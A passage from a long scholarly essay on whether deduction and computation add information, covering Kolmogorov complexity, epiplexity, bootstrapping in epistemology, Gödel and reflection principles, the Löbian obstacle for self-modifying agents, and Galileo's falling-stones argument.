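where I, the mutual information, is the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. Sharpening a blurred photograph of a number plate, for example, can make the plate easier to read but can't add information about it. In Ben's case W is the pair of primes, X is the product and Y is his answer. No two pairs of primes have the same product, so X already carries all 8.2 bits about W, and his divisions cannot raise that figure. Abramsky (2014), in *Two Puzzles About Computation*, recalls an eminent physicist demanding to know how computation could increase information when Shannon's theory rules it out. Abramsky admits that he had no very convincing answer at the time.

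Shannon's measure applies to things that vary at random. Andrei Kolmogorov's applies to a single object, such as one particular string of digits. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. If f is a way of transforming strings, then

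K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where f(x) is the result of applying f to x, K(f) is the length of the shortest program that carries out f, and c is a constant that depends on the programming language but not on x. To see why, notice that one way to print f(x) is to run the shortest program for x and hand its output to the shortest program for f. The constant covers the cost of joining them.

Let x be the product of two thousand-digit primes and let f find prime factors. f can be a few lines of code that try every divisor in turn, so the factors are hardly more complex than the product, even though the program would take far longer than the age of the universe to finish. The blogger kothasuhas applies the same reasoning to all of mathematics in *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*. A short program could list every possible string of symbols and keep those that Lean, a program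 for checking proofs, accepts. By Kolmogorov's measure, then, the collection of all theorems that Lean can check contains very little information.

These results are all correct. They describe what follows from Ben's information but leave out how much work he must do to deduce it.

### Possibilities that are only apparent

Hintikka's solution was to count some of this work as adding information. In *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics* (2005), he points out that some of the possibilities a statement seems to leave open are only apparent, and that people need reasoning to discard them. *Surface information* counts these possibilities as open until someone eliminates them. *Depth information* excludes them from the start, so deduction never increases it. When Ben hears "8,633", it seems possible to him that one of the primes is 53. Dividing by 53 rules this out, which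 increases his surface information but leaves his depth information at 8.2 bits. Hintikka counts both kinds as factual information because both influence what people decide to do.

He worked the idea out for first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some". There, surface information grows when a proof introduces new individuals, meaning objects beyond those already under discussion. Socrates did something similar when he drew diagonals that were not part of the slave boy's original square.

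D'Agostino and Floridi object that this covers too few arguments, because it assigns no information gain to any argument in propositional logic, which deals only with words such as "and", "or", "not" and "if". Hintikka accepted that result because every such argument can be tested mechanically, by listing all the combinations of true and false and checking that the conclusion is true wherever the premises are. But an argument about 100 separate statements has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and a machine checking a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years. Cleverer methods handle many arguments quickly, but nobody has found one that is fast for all of them, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Hintikka had called measures of information that nobody can calculate "well-nigh absurd". D'Agostino and Floridi reply that the same criticism applies to measures that nobody can calculate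 in practice.

### Counting temporary assumptions

Their own measure depends on how far a proof has to go beyond its premises. Suppose Ben has forgotten that Anna's primes were different. He can prove it from the last digit of 8,633:

1. The primes end in 1 and 3, or they end in 7 and 9, since no other last digits give a product ending in 3.
2. If they end in 1 and 3, they are different.
3. If they end in 7 and 9, they are different.
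4. So they are different.

Ben doesn't know which half of the first premise is true, so he can't reach the conclusion directly. He has to suppose that the primes end in 1 and 3, and conclude that they are different. Then he supposes that they do not, infers that they end in 7 and 9, and reaches the same conclusion. D'Agostino and Floridi call such a temporary assumption "virtual information", because the premises do not contain it. If Anna had told him that neither prime ends in 1, he could have ruled out the first half and inferred the second without supposing anything.

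The *depth* of an argument is how many of these assumptions someone must nest inside one another. D'Agostino and Floridi count arguments of depth 0, which need no such assumptions, as truly uninformative. Ben's argument has depth 1. They also show that the work needed to decide whether a conclusion follows at depth k grows no faster than n^(2k+2), where n is the number of symbols in the argument. Doubling the length of an argument therefore multiplies this upper limit by 4 at depth 0, by 16 at depth 1 and by 64 at depth 2. Allowing every depth gives ordinary propositional logic, and the limit becomes exponential.

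This is a good account of why reasoning by cases feels like an achievement. It also distinguishes multiplying from factoring. Ben can multiply 89 by 97 by working out each digit of the product directly from earlier ones, but if he is given only 8,633 and has to factor it, he will generally have to suppose something about the factors and see whether it works. De Araújo complained that the approach could not cover first-order logic in general, and D'Agostino and Larese (2023) have since proposed an extension to first-order logic.

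But by this measure, a long calculation made of direct steps adds no information, even though someone who multiplies two fifty-digit numbers by hand ends up with a number she could not have stated beforehand. Abramsky notes that 3 × 5 = 15 can be useful in either direction, depending on whether a person wants the product or the factors. He suggests that computing makes implicit knowledge explicit, as when Ben gets from "the larger prime factor of 8,633" to "97".

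Abramsky also warns against simply equating the gain with the resources the reasoning uses, since we first need to know what the reasoning achieves. A year-long calculation could produce only a page of meaningless digits, and a good measure of the gain should distinguish that page from a page of chess strategy.

### Epiplexity

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) try to make this distinction. One of their motivating examples is AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. A short program can state the rules of chess and the training method, so by Kolmogorov's measure the trained system contains little information. Yet the system takes megabytes to store, and people have learned about chess from it.

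Finzi and colleagues consider an observer with limited computing time and divide the information in some data into a part that the observer can learn and a part that looks random to it. Their definition works as follows:

1. Let X be the data, which vary at random, and let T be a limit on the number of computing steps.
2. Consider every program P that can, within the limit, both generate data and give the probability P(x) of any particular data x.
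3. For each program, add its own length in bits, |P|, to the average number of bits needed to record the data with its help, E[log₂ 1/P(X)]. E stands for the average. Data to which the program gave a probability of 1/8 cost three bits, so a program that predicts well saves bits.
4. Let P* be the program with the smallest total.

The two parts of that total are then

S_T(X) = |P*|

H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

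S_T(X) is the *epiplexity*, a contraction of "epistemic complexity", and H_T(X) is the *time-bounded entropy*. Both are low for a string of alternating zeros and ones. A long run of coin flips has high time-bounded entropy but low epiplexity, because no program predicts it better than a very short one that assigns every sequence the same probability. English text has more epiplexity, because a program must contain a lot of information about spelling, grammar and subject matter to predict it well.

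To prove that computation can create information for such an observer, Finzi and colleagues use pseudorandom generators. A pseudorandom generator G takes a short random string of k bits, called the seed, and stretches it into a longer string of n bits by a fixed procedure. By definition, no program that runs in polynomial time, which is the usual standard for a feasible computation, can tell the output from real coin flips with more than a negligible advantage. They show that for observers with this much time,

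H_Poly(G(U_k)) > n − 2 − n·ε(k)

where U_k is a random seed and ε(k) is that negligible advantage. A seed of 256 bits could thus yield a million bits that look almost completely random to any feasible observer, although their Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits. The proof is by contradiction. Nothing can compress real coin flips on average, so a fast program that compressed the generator's output noticeably would also distinguish it from coin flips.

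The theorem has two limits. It assumes that pseudorandom generators exist, which nobody has proved, though much of modern cryptography relies on them. The new information is also entirely random. The epiplexity of the output stays close to a constant, so the observer has nothing to learn from it. Finzi and colleagues also prove, on a similar assumption, that data with growing epiplexity exist, but they can guarantee only logarithmic growth, which they regard as very modest. The evidence for large amounts of learnable structure is therefore mainly experimental.

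Time-bounded entropy still helps describe Ben's case. By Shannon's measure, he has no uncertainty about the primes once he has heard their product. But if he has time only to look at the last digit, 65 of the 300 pairs remain possible, and he still lacks about 6 bits, which he gains by finding the factors. If the primes had a thousand digits, no known method would let an ordinary computer factor the product, so being told the factors would help him a great deal.

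### The Game of Life

Finzi and colleagues argue that a limited observer may need to learn more than the rules that produced its data. One of their examples is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step.

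These rules produce recognisable objects. One is the *glider*, a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four steps, shifted one cell diagonally. An observer with plenty of time can predict the board after 4,000 steps by applying the rules 4,000 times, which takes a very short program. An observer with less time can instead notice a glider and move it 1,000 cells along its diagonal, provided nothing is in its way. To do this well, it has to know many kinds of object, their speeds and what happens when they collide. Its program is therefore longer, so the epiplexity is higher for this observer than for the one with more time.

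This fits how people study systems whose basic laws they already know. A chess player who knows all the rules still finds it worth learning about forks and pins. But Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of emergence, which requires the gap between the two observers to keep growing as the board gets larger. They expect a proof to be difficult because small changes to the rules can destroy the objects.

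### How they measure it

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much each one has learned. In the simpler method, they record how many bits the network needs to encode each new batch of data just before training on it, then subtract the number the fully trained network needs for the same batch. The sum of these differences is the estimate of epiplexity. For example, if the network needs 8, 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits for successive batches during training, and the fully trained network needs 2 bits for each, the estimate is 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 bits. On a graph, this is the area between the learning curve and its final level. The estimate is near zero for random data because the curve never falls, and low for very simple data because the curve falls immediately.

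This estimate is only a heuristic, since it does not guarantee that a program of that length exists and runs within the time limit. *Requential Coding* (2026) describes a more rigorous method, in which a student network trains on examples generated by a series of teacher networks. Someone with a copy of the student can reconstruct each example from a message, which is short if the student's predictions are close to the teacher's. Together the messages are enough to reconstruct the final student, and their total length is the estimate. In comparisons by Finzi and colleagues, the heuristic usually gave estimates several times larger, but the two methods mostly ranked data the same way by how much structure it had.

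Their clearest experiment used a simpler relative of the Game of Life, a row of 64 cells in which each cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules of this kind. They trained networks to predict the row after 48 steps, with these results:

| Rule | How the network learned | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Almost perfect very quickly | Low | Low |
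| 30 | No progress | High | Low |
| 54 | Slow, continuing progress | Medium | High |

The three rules are about equally short and take equally long to run, so the amount of computing does not determine how much there is to learn from the result. This supports Abramsky's warning about computational effort.

In a further test with rule 54, the epiplexity of networks that predicted the final row directly rose as they got more computing power, probably because they learned more of the moving patterns. Past a certain point, however, networks that worked through the intermediate rows suddenly did better, and the measured epiplexity dropped. These networks had probably learned the simple rule and had enough computing power to apply it repeatedly. A more capable observer can therefore have lower epiplexity, so epiplexity is not a reliable measure of how much an observer knows.

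Finzi and colleagues also trained networks on records of chess games in two formats. One listed the moves and then the final position, which is easy to work out from the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the network had to infer the moves that might have led to it. This harder order produced more epiplexity. After further training, networks first trained on it did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

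### Structure that is useless or false

The chess result suggests that learned structure can be useful elsewhere, but Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity does not guarantee this. It measures how much structure a network learns, regardless of what that structure is about. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) described the link between epiplexity and usefulness as largely untested. They trained separate language models on five kinds of text and found that epiplexity correlated strongly with average scores on seven other tasks (r = 0.88, p = 0.05). With only five data points, one unusual kind of text could have changed the result considerably.

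They also had language models generate text for training other models. This helped when both models had already learned from human writing, but produced essentially no gain when both started from random settings. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) found that, among problems language models made up for themselves, those calling for induction contained much more learnable structure than those calling for deduction.

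Structure also does not have to be true of anything outside the data. A network could extract a great deal of structure from an invented language. It could do the same with centuries of astrological tables and be no better at predicting anyone's future. Revealing this problem would require checking its predictions against an external source, such as records of what happened to people, rather than against more astrological tables.

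### Where the premises are silent

All these replies concern conclusions that the premises already settle. Suppose Ben, having found 89 and 97, wonders which of them Anna picked first. The product is 8,633 either way, so no valid derivation from the product and the rules of arithmetic can conclude that she picked 89 first, because that conclusion would be false if she had picked 97 first. The data processing inequality implies the same result in terms of bits. The order is one bit of information and the product carries none of it, so nothing Ben computes from the product can carry any of it either. More time or a faster computer would not help, and he would have to ask Anna.

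## Logical arguments about trusting one's own reasoning

When Anna tells Ben which prime she picked first, he learns the answer only if she is reliable. He could check her record against other people's. Nobody can check all their sources against others at once, since people have to look at things to test their eyesight and remember things to test their memory. Philosophers have asked whether a person can use a source to establish that it is reliable, and logicians have asked a similar question about mathematical theories.

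### The fuel gauge

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel raised the problem in 2000 with a driver called Roxanne, who has never checked her fuel gauge. The gauge works, but she has no reason to believe that it does or that it doesn't. Melchior (2020), in *The persuasiveness puzzle about bootstrapping*, sets out her reasoning roughly like this:

1. The tank is full. (She believes this because of the gauge.)
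2. The gauge reads "full". (She sees this.)
3. So the gauge reads "full" and the tank is full.
4. So the gauge was right this time.
5. She does the same on many other days, with various readings.
6. So the gauge is reliable.

Vogel was attacking reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The gauge is reliable, so Roxanne is justified in believing step 1. Her eyesight is reliable too, so she is justified in believing step 2, and the rest follows by logic and ordinary generalising. Reliabilism therefore seems to imply that she can learn that her gauge works by looking at it repeatedly, without checking the tank itself.

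The problem does not depend on the generalisation in step 6. In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum supposes that Roxanne already knows the gauge is either always right or always wrong. A single reading is then enough for her to conclude that it is always right.

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects every theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they have any reason to think it reliable. He called the result "easy knowledge". A simple fact about probability supports him. Let F be "the tank is full" and R be "the gauge reads full". Then

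P(F | R) ≤ 1 − P(R and not F)

because P(R and not F) equals P(R) × P(not F | R), which cannot be more than P(not F | R). Suppose Roxanne starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the gauge will read "full" when the tank is not. After seeing it read "full", she should be at most 80% confident that the tank is full. To end up nearly certain, she must have been nearly certain beforehand that the gauge would not mislead her in this way.

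It is harder to say where the earlier confidence should come from. Van Cleve (2015), in *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?*, states the difficulty as two claims: people must have reason to think perception reliable before they can learn anything by it, and they can have that reason only if they have first learned things by perception. If both are true, nobody learns anything by perception.

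### What is wrong with Roxanne's reasoning

One diagnosis is that Roxanne took no risk, so she gained nothing. Titelbaum makes this precise by defining a "no-lose investigation" of a claim as one that meets three conditions:

1. At the start, the investigator is not justified in believing the claim.
2. She knows at the start that she will not end up justified in believing it false.
3. She knows at the start that if the claim is true, she will end up justified in believing it.

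In his example, a king has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests, truthfully if he has had any and with convincing inventions if he hasn't. The jester tells stories all evening, and they all happen to be true. It would be absurd for the king to treat them as settling the matter, since he would have heard similar stories either way.

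Roxanne is in the same position. Titelbaum imagines that her brother drives and refills the car unpredictably, so that no pattern in the readings could expose a faulty gauge. The readings then carry no information about whether the gauge works, and by the data processing inequality, nothing she computes from them can either. A reliabilist may answer that her evidence also includes the actual fuel level, but she learned that level only from the gauge.

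Titelbaum finds four ways for a theory of justification to rule out no-lose investigations, and each has a price:

- It can say that nobody is justified in believing anything.
- It can deny that people are always justified in believing what follows from their justified beliefs. Roxanne could then be justified in believing that the tank is full and that the gauge reads "full", but not that they match. This makes it hard to explain why deduction is normally safe.
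- It can follow Crispin Wright, who holds that people may trust a few basic sources, such as perception, without evidence. Roxanne's gauge is not one of these. The price is accepting that some trust is unearned.
- It can hold that people who lack justification can always tell that they lack it. Reliabilists reject this, because on their view Roxanne's justification depends on the gauge's mechanism, which she has never examined.

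Another diagnosis is that Roxanne's method is *insensitive*, meaning that she would have reached the same conclusion if the gauge had been broken. Robert Nozick required sensitivity for all knowledge. This awkwardly implies that a woman who sees her hands can know that she has hands but not that she isn't a handless brain being fed illusions, since she would believe she wasn't one even if she were. Melchior therefore requires sensitivity only for *checking* a claim. Roxanne has not checked her gauge, but this alone does not show that she cannot know it works.

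Melchior also explains why the reasoning doesn't persuade anyone who has doubts. If Roxanne wonders whether the gauge works, she will stop believing its readings and lose step 1. Young children, by contrast, believe what they see before they understand that eyesight is a source of information. By the time they can ask whether it is reliable, at around four, they have learned a great deal by using it, and they come to trust it partly on that basis. Michael Bergmann defends such reasoning when the person doesn't doubt the source and shouldn't. This seems a fair description of how people come to trust their senses, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether she should trust hers.

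Michael Cohen (2021), in *Dynamic Introspection*, explains the mistake differently. Noor sees a foreign clock tower pointing to twelve. The clock works, so on the theories at issue she now knows that it is noon. She then reasons that a broken clock could not have given her this knowledge, so the clock must be working. Cohen argues that she has assumed a principle called *perfect recall*, which implies that people can always tell which event gave them their knowledge and, despite its name, is not mainly about memory. Noor can't tell whether she saw a working clock or a broken one that happened to be right, so she may know the time without being able to tell how she came to know it.

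The drawback is that a person can have knowledge and be unable to use it in an apparently harmless argument. The diagnosis may also be too narrow. Cohen applies it only to knowledge, not to justified belief or degrees of confidence, and Roxanne's six steps don't include how she learned that the tank was full. In *Perfect-Recall and Bootstrapping Reasoning* (2025) he makes the more modest claim that this is one defect in bootstrapping reasoning and explains some aspects of it.

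Stewart Cohen's own solution was that people can have reason to trust their eyes without using them. A person can suppose that a card looks red, infer fallibly from this that it is red, and conclude that if the card looks red, it is red. The same argument works for any card and any colour. Van Cleve objects that the experience of a card's looking red is what justifies the belief that it is red, and someone who merely supposes that it looks red isn't having that experience. This objection seems right. Cohen's argument also seems to give easier knowledge than the kind he wanted to avoid, because it would establish that eyesight is reliable without using it.

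### Gödel's second theorem

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A few of the axioms describe adding one, addition and multiplication. The rest are cases of induction: if 0 has some property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA is *consistent* if its axioms don't imply a contradiction, such as 0 = 1.

Kurt Gödel found a way to represent formulas and proofs by numbers, so "Peano arithmetic (PA) has no proof of 0 = 1" becomes a statement about numbers, usually written Con(PA). His second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, implies that if PA is consistent, it cannot prove Con(PA). The same is true of any theory that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list.

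Even if PA could prove Con(PA), the proof would give little reason to believe that PA is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement in its language, including the statement that it is consistent. Someone reassured by such a proof would be reasoning like Roxanne, who uses her gas gauge's own readings to conclude that the gauge is reliable.

Still, it would be odd to believe all the axioms of PA and have no view on whether they contradict one another. Walter Dean gave the name *implicit commitment thesis* to the idea that anyone who accepts a theory's axioms is thereby committed to further statements that the axioms do not prove. The usual candidates are *reflection principles*. For each statement φ, the simplest kind has the form

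If PA proves φ, then φ.

When φ is 0 = 1, this amounts to Con(PA), because 0 = 1 is false.

### Believing what one already relied on

Horsten (2021), in *On Reflection*, describes how a mathematician who accepts PA, and nothing stronger, could come to know that it is consistent:

1. She goes through the axioms and notices that she accepts them all, including induction for any property that she can express in the language of arithmetic. She concludes that she is disposed to believe whatever PA proves.
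2. She realises that if she derived a contradiction, she would have to give up some of the axioms. She has been relying on PA's consistency all along without thinking about it. She must now either become less confident in the axioms or believe that PA is consistent, since it would be irrational to stay completely confident in them while leaving open that they contradict one another.
3. If she keeps her confidence, she uses Gödel's coding to turn her new belief into Con(PA), a statement about numbers that she could not have proved from PA.

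None of these steps is a proof that PA is consistent. The mathematics she uses in steps 1 and 3 proves nothing about numbers that PA did not already prove, and she acquires the new belief at step 2. Horsten says that she is *warranted* in holding this belief but has not *justified* it. She was entitled to rely on PA's consistency while doing arithmetic, and reflection entitles her to believe what she was relying on. Barring some odd accident, she also knows it.

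All of this works only if she had good reasons for accepting the axioms. Horsten compares her with a man who believes whatever a guru teaches, only because he assumes the guru is holy. The man notices that he has been relying on the guru, keeps doing so, and comes to believe that the guru is reliable. He has reflected in the same way she did, but he is not entitled to his conclusion. Reflection can therefore extend a well-supported set of beliefs, but it cannot show whether the set was well supported to begin with.

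Horsten allows that the mathematician may not end up believing in consistency. Some mathematicians who think about the standard axioms of set theory, which are much stronger than PA, find that they are unsure whether a contradiction will eventually turn up. They become slightly more cautious about the axioms but keep using them, which Horsten considers perfectly rational.

Brauer (2022), in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*, wants a stronger conclusion, that people can be fully justified in believing reflection principles. Brauer calls someone *mathematically certain* of a claim if she has no mathematical grounds for doubting it. The argument runs as follows:

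1. Suppose she is certain of some axioms but has grounds for doubting that if they prove φ, then φ.
2. There must then be a mathematically plausible scenario in which the axioms prove φ and φ is false.
3. In any such scenario at least one axiom is false, because valid proofs from true axioms have true conclusions.
4. So she has grounds for doubting an axiom, which contradicts the supposition.

If this works, she can repeat it. She can add the reflection principles to her axioms, be certain of the larger theory, and then add reflection principles for that theory. It follows that, for any list of axioms a computer could produce, she cannot be certain that the list contains everything she can be certain of and nothing else.

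But the argument covers only theories that someone is certain of. Brauer's main example is a theory with a few simple axioms about addition and multiplication, and no induction. Extending the argument to theories that people merely have good reason to believe would imply that nobody ever has good reason to believe an inconsistent theory. Yet Gottlob Frege seems to have had good reasons for his axioms before Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902. Anyone seriously worried that PA is inconsistent is also already worried that its axioms are not all true, so she will deny that she was certain of them. Brauer has shown that doubts about a theory's consistency go together with doubts about its axioms, but has not removed either doubt.

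### Accepting a theory and stopping there

Dean himself thinks the implicit commitment thesis is false for some theories. He calls a theory *epistemically stable* if there is a coherent reason for accepting it that does not oblige anyone to accept anything the theory cannot prove, and he gives two examples.

In the first, a *finitist* accepts only mathematics that she can build up step by step from finite sequences. William Tait argued that this amounts to primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory that allows much less induction than PA. Nicolai and Piazza (2018), in *The Implicit Commitment of Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core*, explain why she should be wary of reflection. If she applied a somewhat stronger reflection principle than the one above to a modest part of what she accepts, she would get all of PA's induction, which goes beyond what she thinks legitimate.

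Dean's other example comes from Daniel Isaacson, who holds that PA captures exactly the truths people can see from understanding what the whole numbers are. To see that Con(PA) is true, a person also has to think about proofs and whether they could lead to a contradiction, and those are not ideas about numbers.

Brauer answers that the finitist can accept each axiom of her theory but cannot survey the theory as a whole, because that requires a general idea of a function, which she lacks. She therefore never accepts the theory in the way the thesis requires. Brauer concedes more to Isaacson, granting that a creature might understand numbers well enough to accept PA without having any general concept of proof, and that it would not be committed to Con(PA). The thesis then applies only to those who have the concept, which thousands of undergraduates acquire every year.

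Nicolai and Piazza propose a compromise. On their view, anyone who accepts a theory is committed at least to the claim that its axioms are true, and any further commitment depends on why they accepted the theory. They show how to add this claim to the theory, using a new word for "true", without proving anything new about numbers. Their proposal fits the examples well. Dean's cases are good evidence that people can accept PA without being obliged to believe Con(PA). Horsten agrees that there is no such obligation, and Dean's cases don't refute his weaker claim.

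### Repeating the step

Someone who has come to believe Con(PA) can add it to PA as an axiom. Gödel's theorem applies to the new theory too, so she can repeat the step:

T₀ = PA

T₁ = T₀ + Con(T₀)

T₂ = T₁ + Con(T₁)

and so on. Each theory proves something that the one before it could not. She can then combine them all into a theory T_ω, where ω is the first *ordinal* after all the finite numbers. Ordinals are a way of continuing to count past infinity. T_ω cannot prove its own consistency either, so she can add that and get T_(ω+1), and keep going.

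In 1939 Alan Turing showed that such sequences can prove any true statement of the form "every number passes this test", if a computer could carry out the test on each number separately. For each such statement, some version of T_(ω+1) proves it. For example, if every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, then some version of T_(ω+1) proves that. In 1962 Solomon Feferman added reflection principles instead of consistency statements, and described each new set of axioms as expressing "a certain trust" in the previous one. He showed that suitable sequences, continued far enough, prove every true statement of arithmetic.

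It looks as if a person could learn all of arithmetic by starting with PA and repeatedly trusting what she already believes. The catch is in the words "some version". T_ω combines infinitely many theories, so anyone who wants to work with it needs a finite description of them, such as a program that lists them. Many different programs produce the same list, and Turing chose a very unusual one:

1. At step n, the program tests every number up to n. If they all pass, it lists Tₙ.
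2. If any number has failed, it lists T_(ω+1) instead, the very theory that the program is helping to define. (Programs can be written to refer to themselves in this way.)
3. If the statement is true, no number ever fails, and the program lists T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, as it should.
4. Someone working in T_(ω+1) can now argue as follows. Suppose a number fails. Then T_ω includes T_(ω+1), one of whose axioms is that T_ω is consistent. So T_ω proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. But T_(ω+1) has an axiom that T_ω is consistent. So no number fails.

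The proof is valid, but it would not persuade anyone who didn't already believe the conclusion. If some number failed the test, T_(ω+1) would be inconsistent, so a person has to know that every number passes before trusting the theory. With an ordinary program that lists T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, T_(ω+1) leaves infinitely many true statements of this kind unproved. The extra information came from the choice of program, as if someone had told Ben which prime Anna picked first. Feferman's result depends on a similar choice.

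Adding consistency statements in the straightforward way gives new theorems, and someone with good reasons for PA has fairly good reasons to believe the first few. But Horsten notes that mathematicians can extend their knowledge much further by adopting stronger axioms about sets of numbers. They then need separate reasons for those axioms.

### Löb's theorem

PA cannot prove Con(PA), which is one reflection principle. In 1955 Martin Löb showed which of the others it can prove:

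If PA proves "if PA proves X, then X", then PA proves X.

Unless PA proves X, it cannot prove that its proofs of X can be trusted. For example, PA proves "if PA proves that 37 × 37 = 1,369, then 37 × 37 = 1,369", but only because the multiplication can be carried out in PA.

Löb's theorem follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose PA proves "if PA proves X, then X". Adding "X is false" to PA as an axiom gives a larger theory, which proves that PA does not prove X. But if PA does not prove X, adding "X is false" cannot produce a contradiction. So the larger theory proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent. "X is false" therefore contradicts PA, so PA proves X.

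Löb's theorem also creates a problem for standard logics of knowledge, which philosophers, economists and computer scientists use to model rational agents. These logics assume that whatever an agent knows is true, and that the agent knows this about itself. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that if the agent can also form sentences that refer to themselves, these assumptions lead to a contradiction by the same reasoning as Löb's proof. It offers two weaker logics that avoid the contradiction. The usual logics remain safe for models in which no agent reasons about such sentences.

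### Trusting a successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), applied the theorem to an agent that can build other agents or rewrite its own program. An agent "tiles" if it would build a successor like itself, which would build another, and so on, like tiles repeating across a floor. Their difficulty arises in a few steps:

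1. An agent takes an action only if it can prove in PA that the action is safe.
2. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule. The successor will meet situations that the builder cannot foresee, so the builder can't check each of its actions in advance.
3. The builder can prove that the successor will take only actions that PA proves safe.
4. To conclude that the successor will act safely, the builder also needs "if PA proves an action safe, it is safe".
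5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this only for actions that it already proves safe.

The builder therefore cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as well as it does. This is called the Löbian obstacle. If the builder uses PA together with reflection principles for PA, it can approve a successor that uses plain PA, but that successor can approve only something even weaker. Each generation can prove less than the one before, which is the reverse of bootstrapping.

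Giving the agents more trust can go wrong too. In *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2014), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares describe an agent that has to press a button eventually, but can choose any day to do it. If it can trust its later versions without limit, it can reason that tomorrow's version will get the button pressed, and so do nothing today. Each later version reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed.

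The problem has partial remedies. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that it becomes easier if the successor is allowed to think but not act. The builder can then check each proof the successor hands back, without having to trust the successor's proofs in general. For a program that rewrites itself, this could mean putting some parts of its code off limits. Weaver also notes that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had constructed two endless chains of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff said that their methods only partly addressed the underlying puzzles. Weaver offers another solution, which replaces "provable" with a different notion, "assertible".

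These remedies mostly concern successors that resemble their builders. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a harder case, in which the successor is more intelligent than its builder and the builder may not fully understand its own goals. A proof that the successor reasons correctly would not help much if the builder had given it the wrong goals.

Bill Hibbard objects in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that successful AI systems rely on statistical learning and not on logical proof. An agent that proves things about its surroundings also has to assume how likely various surroundings are, so its conclusions are no more reliable than those assumptions. This is a good reason to doubt that the Löbian obstacle will stop anyone from building a more capable system. Programs that evaluate their own changes can use tests instead of proofs, and Abram Demski's *Understanding Trust* studies tiling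 for agents that choose whatever they expect to have the best results on average. But test results are direct evidence only about the situations tested, and the proof was meant to cover situations the successor would face that its builder could not foresee.

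## Historical cases of discovery from premises already held

A proof can cover cases that nobody has tested, and scientists have sometimes hoped to learn about nature the same way. In Galileo's *Dialogue*, one character says he is sure, without any experiment, where a stone dropped from the mast of a moving ship will land. Galileo's best-known argument of this kind is about falling bodies.

### Galileo's two stones

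Aristotle's followers held that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones, in proportion to their weight. In *Two New Sciences* (1638), Galileo argues against them roughly like this:

1. Suppose that heavier bodies always fall faster. A large stone falls with a speed of eight, say, and a small one with a speed of four.
2. Tie them together. The small stone holds the large one back and the large one hurries the small one along, so the pair falls at a speed between four and eight.
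3. But the pair weighs more than the large stone alone, so by step 1 it falls faster than eight.
4. It cannot do both, so the supposition is false.

Step 4 refutes a theory, but replacing it requires the further premise that the speed of fall depends only on weight. The philosopher James Robert Brown, in *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism*, says it is already obvious after step 4 that all bodies fall at the same speed. With the further premise, this can be derived. Two identical one-kilogram stones fall at the same speed. Tied together, they fall at a speed between their separate speeds, which must be that same speed, so two kilograms fall as fast as one. Tying on a third stone gives the same result for three kilograms, and starting with lighter stones covers fractions of a kilogram.

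The conclusion therefore follows, but in air the extra premise is false. Brown himself notes that a cannon ball lands before a musket ball. If both are iron and the cannon ball has ten times the radius, it has 1,000 times the weight but only about 100 times the air resistance at the same speed. After a drop long enough for air resistance to balance each ball's weight, the cannon ball falls about three times as fast. Tied together, the two balls weigh more than the cannon ball alone but fall about half a percent more slowly. Similarly, a skydiver with an open parachute weighs more than the skydiver alone would but falls more slowly.

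The argument doesn't settle what happens in a vacuum either. Brown points out that red bodies might have fallen faster than blue ones. Tying two red stones together doesn't make them redder, so no contradiction would arise. Speed might also have depended on material, in which case lead tied to aluminium would fall at an intermediate speed. Galileo seems to have seen this, because his conclusion from the two stones covers only bodies of the same density. Around 1590 he had used a similar argument while believing that lead would fall faster than wood even in a vacuum.

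Galileo turned to observation for objects made of different materials. They fall at very different speeds in water but at nearly the same speed in air, so he inferred that the difference would vanish in a vacuum. Measurements from the MICROSCOPE satellite, reported in 2022, confirmed that titanium and platinum fall at the same rate to within a few parts in 10¹⁵.

### Where the knowledge comes from

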